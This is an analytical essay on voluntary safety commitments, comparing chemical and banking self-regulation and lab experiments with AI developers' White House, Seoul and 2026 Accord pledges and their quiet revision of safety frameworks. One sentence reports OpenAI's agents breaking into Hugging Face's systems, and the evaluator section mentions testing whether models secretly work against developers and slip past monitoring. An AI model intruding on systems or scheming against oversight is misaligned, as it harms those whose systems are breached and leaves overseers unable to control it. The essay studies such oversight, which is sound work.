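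In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from individual plants. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores.

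Firms that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members. Large firms and well-known firms were also more likely to be members, and they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members', by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. Non-members' annual rate of improvement in total emissions also rose more after the programme began, by about 11 percentage points compared with about 2 for members.

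King and Lenox interpret this result cautiously. When they allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, although that test depends heavily on the few firms that joined late or left early. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately, or they may already have made the cheapest cuts. The study also did not examine accidents, which the codes were meant to prevent too. It gives good reason to doubt that membership reduced pollution, but only weak evidence that it made pollution worse.

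The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years, and non-members made more progress than members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to firms that had not joined. If so, membership partly protected a company from scrutiny, and some of the code's benefit came from cuts by firms that never adopted it.

Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that an individual firm has too little reason to prevent self-regulation from failing, because the harm often falls on the industry as a whole. King and Lenox add that a trade association that exists to protect a reputation can do so by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

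They contrast the chemical code with a programme that US nuclear power companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that programme highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than the chemical code, and regulation limited the competition between them. A government regulator also backed it. The industry body twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, and one of those plants had to shut down. The programme imposed no fines itself, but its members knew that the regulator could act on its findings.

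### After outside checks arrived

The chemical association eventually added outside checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry answered the criticism that year by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. A few years later the association began to require independent auditors to certify its members' management systems. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise".

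This is encouraging, but new rules are not evidence that factories are cleaner. An auditor can certify that a company has goals, procedures and trained staff even if its emissions have not changed. To find out whether the new rules reduced emissions, researchers would need to repeat the comparison between members and non-members for the years after certification began, again accounting for which companies chose to join.

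According to King, the more effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, have somebody impartial to judge compliance, and give members a forum for changing the rules. By that account, certification helps most when somebody with power over the company reads the certificate and cares about its contents.

### The rise and end of the banks' alliance

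Banks made a similar promise about climate change, and it lasted less than five years. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations support. Members promised to bring the emissions from the activities they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining. The alliance had no fines for banks that missed their targets. Its membership grew to more than 140 banks.

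The six largest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024 and January 2025. Republican politicians had accused financial climate groups of boycotting oil companies and breaking competition law, and Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency. Large Canadian and Japanese banks soon followed. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to relax the rule that their targets must be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer anyway, and in October the members voted to close the alliance.

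Each large bank that left made membership worth less to the others, as the three-choice model would predict. When Barclays left, it said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. Relaxing the rules did little to help, because strict rules were only part of the problem. In the United States, belonging to the alliance had become a legal and political risk, so banks faced more pressure to abandon the commitment than to keep it.

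The collapse removed the common standard against which outsiders could compare the banks, but it doesn't prove that the banks changed how they lend. Several said they would keep their own climate targets after leaving, and a bank could also have stayed to the end without changing any of its loans.

### Paying to punish free riders

Treaties and codes differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of a sanction. In a laboratory, researchers can add a sanction and change nothing else. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, did this with a game for groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group gained 1.6 but the contributor got back only 0.4. Each player therefore did best by contributing nothing,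 even though the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

The same people played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which they could see what each player had contributed and pay to reduce that player's earnings. In groups that stayed together, players contributed a little under 40% of their tokens without punishment and about 85% with it. In groups whose membership changed every round, punishment raised contributions from about 20% to nearly 60%.

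Fehr and Gächter also found that players punished free riders heavily, even when it cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further a player fell below the group's standard, the heavier the punishment. In the theory of self-enforcing agreements, a threat fails if the injured party would rather forgive. Many of these players did not forgive, apparently because they were angry. Anger may influence a government or a company's board less than it influences a student.

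Without punishment, contributions in such games usually start at a moderate level and decline. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to cooperate but want to give somewhat less than others do. Suppose everyone gives 90% of the group's average contribution in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, they will be giving fewer than 4 by the tenth round, even though nobody decided to stop cooperating. Companies that each aim to be only slightly less strict than the industry average can drift in the same way.

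### Pledges and grades from other players

Most commitments on frontier AI include no procedure for punishing parties that break them. They are closer to pledge and review, the method of the Paris Agreement on climate change, in which each party announces what it will do and the others comment on it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this method with 195 students in groups of five in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*.

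Each player had 20 chips, 5 worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer out of 100, a "catastrophe" was certain and each player lost €20. Above 50, each further chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player on average. A €1 chip contributed above 50 therefore returned €0.45 to the player who gave it up and €2.25 to the group, so players were always tempted to leave the sacrifice to others.

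Players chose a group target, announced individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. Some groups had no review. In the others, players gave each other school grades, either after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Review raised players' targets and pledges much more than their actual contributions. Proposals for the group target rose by about 13 chips when the grades came after the pledges or at the end, and pledges rose too. Grading at the end had the best result, with players contributing 19% more than in groups without review and the average chance of catastrophe falling from 84% to 62%. The difference in contributions was of borderline statistical significance, with nine or ten groups in each version of the game. For the two earlier kinds of review,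 it could easily have been chance.

Some groups did very well without any sanction, and what they had in common is more informative than the averages.

| Chips contributed by the group | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Average given per player in the first stage | Average number of free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 94 | 91 | 12.6 | 0.1 |
| 51 to 74 | 22 | 91 | 85 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
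| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85 | 75 | 5.8 | 1.7 |

All the successful groups had high pledges, but so did some that failed. The successful and failed groups differed most in what players did early on. When players saw someone hold back in the first stage, those who had been willing to cooperate reduced their own contributions in the second. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that one or two free riders, meaning players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, almost guarantee a bad result.

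The grades show the same preference for contributions over pledges. Before anyone had contributed, players gave better grades for higher pledges. At the end, after accounting for contributions, they gave worse grades for higher pledges, because people who had promised a lot often fell short. Players also graded themselves better than others graded them, by 0.7 to 1.2 grades on average depending on when the review took place, which is a reason for caution when companies assess their own compliance.

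Pledge and review may work better if pledges depend on one another. In another experiment, players proposed contributions that took effect only if everyone accepted the whole set, and this did make groups better off. Players willing to cooperate could find out whether the others were too before giving anything up.

### What applies to a few rival AI developers

Of these cases, Responsible Care is most like the Seoul commitments. Under both, companies are expected to have goals and procedures, but they set the levels themselves and report their own progress. King and Lenox's results give reason to expect little from such rules alone, particularly if customers and legislators take a signature as proof of good conduct. Their finding that dirtier firms were more likely to join matters less here, because most leading developers have signed something.

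The gap between pledges and contributions probably exists in frontier AI too. When outsiders grade safety frameworks, companies can improve their grades by writing better documents, which is far easier than delaying a model. Grades based on what a company did when its model approached a threshold would be harder to earn.

The size of the laboratory effects doesn't carry over to frontier AI. Nobody in Fehr and Gächter's game could gain a lasting lead by contributing less, and the players saw every contribution immediately. They also couldn't retaliate against whoever had punished them, because they didn't know who it was. An AI developer that carries on while its rivals pause may win their customers for years, and the rivals may not find out in time. A government that punishes a foreign developer can expect that developer's government to respond. Companies have few lawful ways to punish each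 other, since competition law can restrict joint penalties, as it did in the chemical industry.

Having only a few parties could make compliance more or less likely. A handful of developers can watch each other more easily than 1,500 chemical firms can, and treaties among few countries seem to work better. But in experiments with groups of five students, one or two free riders were enough to discourage the rest, and leading AI developers have much more to gain from free riding than the students did. The nuclear companies managed to cooperate in a small group partly because, unlike AI developers, they hardly competed with each other.

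The banks' experience is relevant to any commitment whose main reward is a government's goodwill. American developers depend on the federal government for contracts, permits and export licences. If a new administration saw safety commitments as an obstacle, companies could face pressure to drop them, and the first to do so would make it harder for the others to keep theirs.

King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined the industry's code. Developers have no comparable duty to publish measurements of dangerous capabilities or of how well their safeguards work. Without such data, a researcher testing whether the Seoul signatories had become safer than other developers would have to rely mostly on what the companies chose to disclose.

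## How far companies and governments have done what they signed

Companies often rewrite their safety rules after signing a commitment, so a company can follow its current rules and still fall short of its promise. Judging the company against the text as it stood on the day of signing is fairer. This also protects the company, since conduct that the original wording allowed is not a breach, even if it is disappointing.

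### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had kept them. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and restricts access to staff who need it.

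The researchers searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024. They gave a point only if they found evidence in that material that the company had done what the indicator described, and they ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Apple joined a year after the first signatories, so it had only five months to produce evidence.

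| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and sound | 92% | Companies with no such models received full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do; 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
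| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Testing by simulated attack | 35% | Seven showed internal testing; two covered every risk listed |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
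| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The 17% average for model weights includes a score of zero for Palantir, as in Wang and colleagues' summary. In their detailed scores, Palantir gets full marks, which raises the average to 23%. With either score, at least ten of the 16 companies published no evidence that they protect their weights in the ways they promised.

The labelling score overstates compliance, because many companies received credit when they had nothing to label. Without the labelling commitment, the overall average would be about 47%.

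Every company described its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations, which might not help sales. The three-choice model would predict this pattern for promises without penalties.

### What a missing document can prove

The scores measure what companies chose to disclose, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged them to publish anything. A company that scored zero on model weights may have excellent security that it doesn't describe because the details could help a thief, so outsiders can't judge its security from the score. Missing disclosures are stronger evidence of non-compliance with the public reporting commitment, because companies had promised to publish, although the researchers could still have overlooked a document.

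The scores were also too generous because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the same company also acted against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

The low scores are also harder to interpret because the original promises covered only some models. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Wang and colleagues scored each company's leading model at the end of 2024. A company that had built nothing stronger since signing could argue that several of the promises did not yet apply to it.

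The wording was vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements. They agreed on 75.6%, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree on about half. If careful researchers with the same documents disagree this often about whether a company has kept a promise, legislators and journalists will struggle to judge it too.

A single round of scores also can't show whether compliance rose or fell. Nobody scored the companies on the same indicators before they signed, so the study can't separate the effect of the commitments from what the companies would have done anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Scoring the companies every year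 on the same indicators would show drift.

### The Seoul deadline

Each signatory of the Seoul commitments made one promise that is much easier to check, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Ten of the 16 original signatories had done so when the summit ended: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Several of them published only in the final two weeks.

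xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models it had not yet begun to develop. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date too, and published the revision in August 2025. This was late and partial performance, but xAI did eventually deliver a framework that no one could have forced it to write.

Four more companies joined after the Seoul summit, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, also published frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore counted 12 frameworks among 20 signatories in the spring of 2025, and still counted 12 that December. Nearly every company that published a framework did so by the first deadline or soon afterwards, and the deadline put little further pressure on the rest once it had passed.

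Newer counts of published safety frameworks will be a weaker measure of voluntary compliance. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU also expects the most advanced developers to have one. If another signatory publishes a framework now, it may be doing so to obey a law rather than to keep its promise from Seoul.

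The eight companies missing from METR's count were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax. Some had probably stopped competing at the frontier. Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, and 01.AI gave up training its largest models in early 2025. These companies had still promised a document by a certain date. If they believed the Seoul commitments no longer covered them, they could easily have published a page explaining why.

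The absent Chinese companies still face oversight under Chinese law, which requires developers to register public AI services and assess their security, with a strong emphasis on the content those services produce. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, also signed domestic safety commitments on testing and transparency, but these do not replace the thresholds that each Seoul signatory agreed to set. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers, never signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments do not cover them.

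Publishing a framework was the easier part of the promise. Ten of the original signatories did so by the deadline, but that is little evidence of how many would stop a training run.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented complaint about a breach concerns Google. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to subscribers and developers, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. Google did not publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, with the release. In early April, a Google executive said that the release was experimental and that the company had already tested the model internally. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April.

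Google also gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to the model only after the March release, as the company later told *Time*. Other outside testers had examined the model, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers.

In August 2025, 60 members of the British Parliament from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed schedule, and to name the governments and other outsiders that had tested each model. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks.

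On a strict reading, Google did not break its White House or Seoul commitments by publishing a model card three weeks late. In the White House commitments, it agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations, but the text gives no deadline. In Seoul, it agreed to assess risks before deployment and to be open about how it did so, again without a date for each model. But the reports exist partly so that outsiders can judge a model before relying on it, and outsiders could not do that during those three weeks.

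The access Google gave the British institute is harder to defend. At Bletchley in 2023, Google was among the companies that agreed to let governments test models before release. The agreement was a general statement of cooperation that did not promise access to every model, so Google could say it was free to choose which models to share. On that reading, a company can withhold its most capable model from testing and still claim to comply.

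Google's use of the word "experimental" shows how a company can drift from its commitments by interpreting them more narrowly. It can keep every promise about deployed models if it doesn't count a release with millions of potential users as deployed. OpenAI also relied on a definition in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Its argument was stronger than Google's, because OpenAI already had more capable models and the commitments were about the most advanced ones.

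Google faced no penalty, and the British government took no public action against it. Google published a model card when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The letter may have contributed, but so may criticism from researchers or the fact that Google did not call the new release experimental.

### What governments did after the summits

Governments have a good record on the promises they made at Bletchley, which were mostly to cooperate and do research. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed. The institutes formed an international network, and at a meeting in November 2024 they agreed on six broad principles for assessing risk. Governments also supported an international scientific report on AI safety. Bengio led it, and the first full version came out in January 2025.

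Governments could easily keep their promises on research institutes, because the institutes need only modest budgets and did not stop any company from doing what it wanted. They made much less progress on their more demanding aim from Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said there that they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk and discuss proposals in Paris, but the Paris summit produced no thresholds. This is hard to call a breach, because the ministers had promised only to work towards them.

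The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons, to sign the Paris declaration, which about 60 other parties endorsed, including China. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Neither country broke a commitment by refusing, and refusing is more honest than signing a promise a government doesn't intend to keep.

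A year later, both countries signed again. MeriTalk reported that the United States joined the EU, Britain, China, Iran and Russia in endorsing the non-binding declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. "Secure and trusted AI" is only one of its seven themes, which also include access to AI resources, economic growth and AI for science. The declaration probably requires very little of the United States or Iran, since both could sign it without difficulty.

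### When administrations change

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI, which had required companies to report large training runs. The companies' voluntary promises from 2023 had no expiry date, and Wang and colleagues point out that they remained in place. But the administration that had collected those promises and said it would remind companies of them was gone, and nobody in government now had much reason to ask about them.

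The institutes proved more durable. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and narrowed its mission, but it kept testing models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's institute survived the change from a Conservative to Labour government in 2024. The new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus from bias to crime and national security. Both institutes had staff, budgets and working relationships with companies, so a new government could redirect them more easily than abolish them.

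A government can also change direction without an election. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Three months later, he endorsed what he called "self-policing" by the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as an apparent move in the other direction. The law firm thinks the June order responded to the cybersecurity risks of new models, and concern about those risks was still rising in September.

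### The first ten weeks of the White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 set no deadlines. On 3 December, officials met representatives of all six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same date, they are to announce a process for introducing internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

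These dates make the Accord much easier to check. The promise on board committees is still the weakest, since a company whose committee first meets in March could say it had aimed for January.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have named outside assessors by early December. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI still had several weeks left, and may have chosen assessors without announcing them.

Anthropic began its plan to bring in independent evaluators before the Accord existed, so the Accord can't have been the reason for the plan, though it may have helped Anthropic keep to it. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a deal with the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update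 on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access", and cited both the September promise and the Accord.

The Accord allows both arrangements, but they differ in how independent the evaluators are. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially, and a nonprofit like METR fits that standard better than Accenture does. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, so Accenture has a strong interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic.

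On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look at alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

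METR has broader terms at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes METR's terms. Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
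|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except for customer data, legal advice, model architecture and a few other categories | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves employees in advance; Apollo must involve the company before a substantive talk with anyone else |
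| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories agreed beforehand; METR may say publicly if they go too far | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors in OpenAI's programme seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that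 it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

In its November announcement, OpenAI said that the assessments support its commitments under the Accord. thezvi thinks that is plausibly true but that OpenAI has not met Altman's earlier pledge, which the announcement left out. The Accord was the weaker promise, but it came later and had the president's signature, so it may have made it easier for OpenAI to measure itself against the Accord and do less than Altman had offered.

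The steps OpenAI did take are also hard to credit to the Accord, because the company had plenty of other reasons to act. It was already under pressure after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, accusing it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's chief executive had also made a public pledge, and a rival had already admitted evaluators.

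Federal officials have started to follow up on the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force Trump created in October has a working group on the Accord and is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that ignored them. One of the leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, whose power over deceptive companies gives the warning more weight than the Accord's text does.

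The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. All six met with officials on 3 December, but the meeting produced dates and no technical standards. Crowell & Moring note that regular meetings between competitors could raise antitrust concerns, and that private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company that skips these meetings could therefore be following legal advice.

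## How safety thresholds are rewritten after signing

The Seoul commitments let companies revise their safety frameworks. A company about to reach one of its own thresholds can therefore loosen the threshold, explain the change and comply with the new version, which avoids both stopping and breaking its promise.

Laws that refer to these frameworks also let developers weaken them. In California, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. If it changes the framework substantially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the new version can be weaker than the old one.

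### Counting the changes that companies disclose

*Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much readers could learn about these changes from the companies' explanations. Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the 12 developers that had published one, along with nine companion documents and everything the companies had released to explain their revisions. Five developers had published only one version. The other seven had made 19 revisions in total, and Zhu compared the texts before and after 12 of those revisions.

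The comparison went commitment by commitment, and a commitment was any statement of what the company does, will do or may do. Zhu looked for each one in the newer text and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change was material if it altered at least one of these:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
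- how firmly the company is bound
- what it will disclose
- what follows from a test result

Zhu did not count rewording or renumbering as material changes. Dropping an item from a list that began with "including" was material, but dropping one from a list that began with "for example" was not, because removing an example left the underlying rule the same. If a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened.

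Zhu then classified each change by what someone would learn from reading only the company's account of the revision. A change was announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account identified the right group of commitments without explaining how they had changed, and silent if the account did not mention them. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence", so this change was partially announced.

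Companies had published an account for eight of the 12 revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes.

| Type of change | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
| Strengthened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
| Added | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |
| All | 140 (36%) | 134 (34%) | 118 (30%) | 392 |

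Zhu reports that 64% of material changes were silent, but this includes changes that were partially announced. Companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening completely as a weakening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. That could be deliberate, or it could happen because the people who write changelogs summarise revisions by theme and are keener to describe what they have added.

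xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them. The Seoul text requires one, so xAI arguably broke its commitment, even where the new wording was reasonable.

### Whether the frameworks are getting weaker

Across all 12 revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) were weakenings, removals or moves to another document. Leaving out the changes that went in both directions reduces this to 70%. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as material changes lowers the 75% to 48%. These percentages don't weight changes by importance, so a new promise to publish a report counts the same as a deleted promise to stop training. The study therefore shows that companies usually loosen existing promises when they edit them, but not that the frameworks have become weaker overall.

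Some changes don't come with a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing its framework but kept the label "1.1". The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones, and the replacement left out the words "match or".

A redline, a copy with every edit marked, solves much of this problem. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, and the one Zhu checked marked all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two of those changes unclear or unmentioned. But readers still have to work out which edits matter. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, which would take them very little work.

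### How reliable the counts are

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of the rest. Zhu had Claude repeat the coding three times, re-examined every entry where a repeat gave a different code, and gave those entries to copies of the model that had not seen the earlier codes. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50 entries.

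They agreed very closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction, scoring at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Their totals for the same sample were still close to Zhu's. They found that 52% and 55% of changes were not fully announced, compared with Zhu's 58%.

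The split between silent and partially announced changes shifted a lot during these checks. The share coded as completely silent fell from 53% in an earlier round to 30% in the final one. The share that companies did not fully announce only fell from 67% to 64%, so it is the safer number to quote.

Zhu was the only human coder, and all the models used came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Recoding the documents with other people or another company's models could show whether this affected the results. Zhu also didn't compare AI companies with other industries, so the study can't show whether they disclose less than, say, banks do when revising their internal risk rules.

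### Wording before and after

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, listed changes to two developers' frameworks, including Google DeepMind's. It concluded that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation when a company publishes no reasons. It also scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and Anthropic came first with 34%. Anthropic rewrote its framework a few months later, so the score applies to commitments the company has since replaced.

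These examples come from *Silent Revision*, which draws on some of the SaferAI comparisons.

| Company and date of revision | Before | After | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exemption for models derived from safer ones | Derived models ordinarily need no additional safety measures | Nothing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Would continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside testing at OpenAI's discretion | Nothing |
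| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards did not depend on rivals' releases | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Listed in the changelog |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outsiders would test its safeguards | No commitment to use outsiders for this | No account |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety case "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Not clearly announced |
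| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold gave doubled AI progress as an example, measured against 2020–2024 | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Meta, April 2026 | Would not release a high-risk model | May release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Listed in the changelog |

Changing "will" to "may" is a small edit that makes the promise impossible to break. If Google DeepMind promises to update a safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) and doesn't, outsiders can point to a breach. But if it promises an update only when it considers one necessary, it can always say that it considered none necessary.

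OpenAI's exemption covers models made by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing another model that is below its "High" risk threshold. Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and fine-tuning means training a model further on particular material. The exemption makes sense for compressed copies, which are rarely more capable than the original, but less sense for fine-tuned models, because extra training on virology papers could teach a model something dangerous that the original didn't know. Since the exemption applies only "ordinarily", OpenAI may still test such a model, but it doesn't have to.

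OpenAI was more open about its clause on competitors. When it announced the change, it said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous capability from OpenAI's customers may protect nobody if it is already freely available elsewhere.

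Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, and Anthropic had a similar exception from 2024. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second could cite it to relax its own, and a third could then cite both. SaferAI warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

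### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling" or delay releasing new models. The policy made a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe.

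The second version, in October 2024, softened the promise to pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve temporary measures. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic still promised to pause training in some circumstances if its security wasn't good enough.

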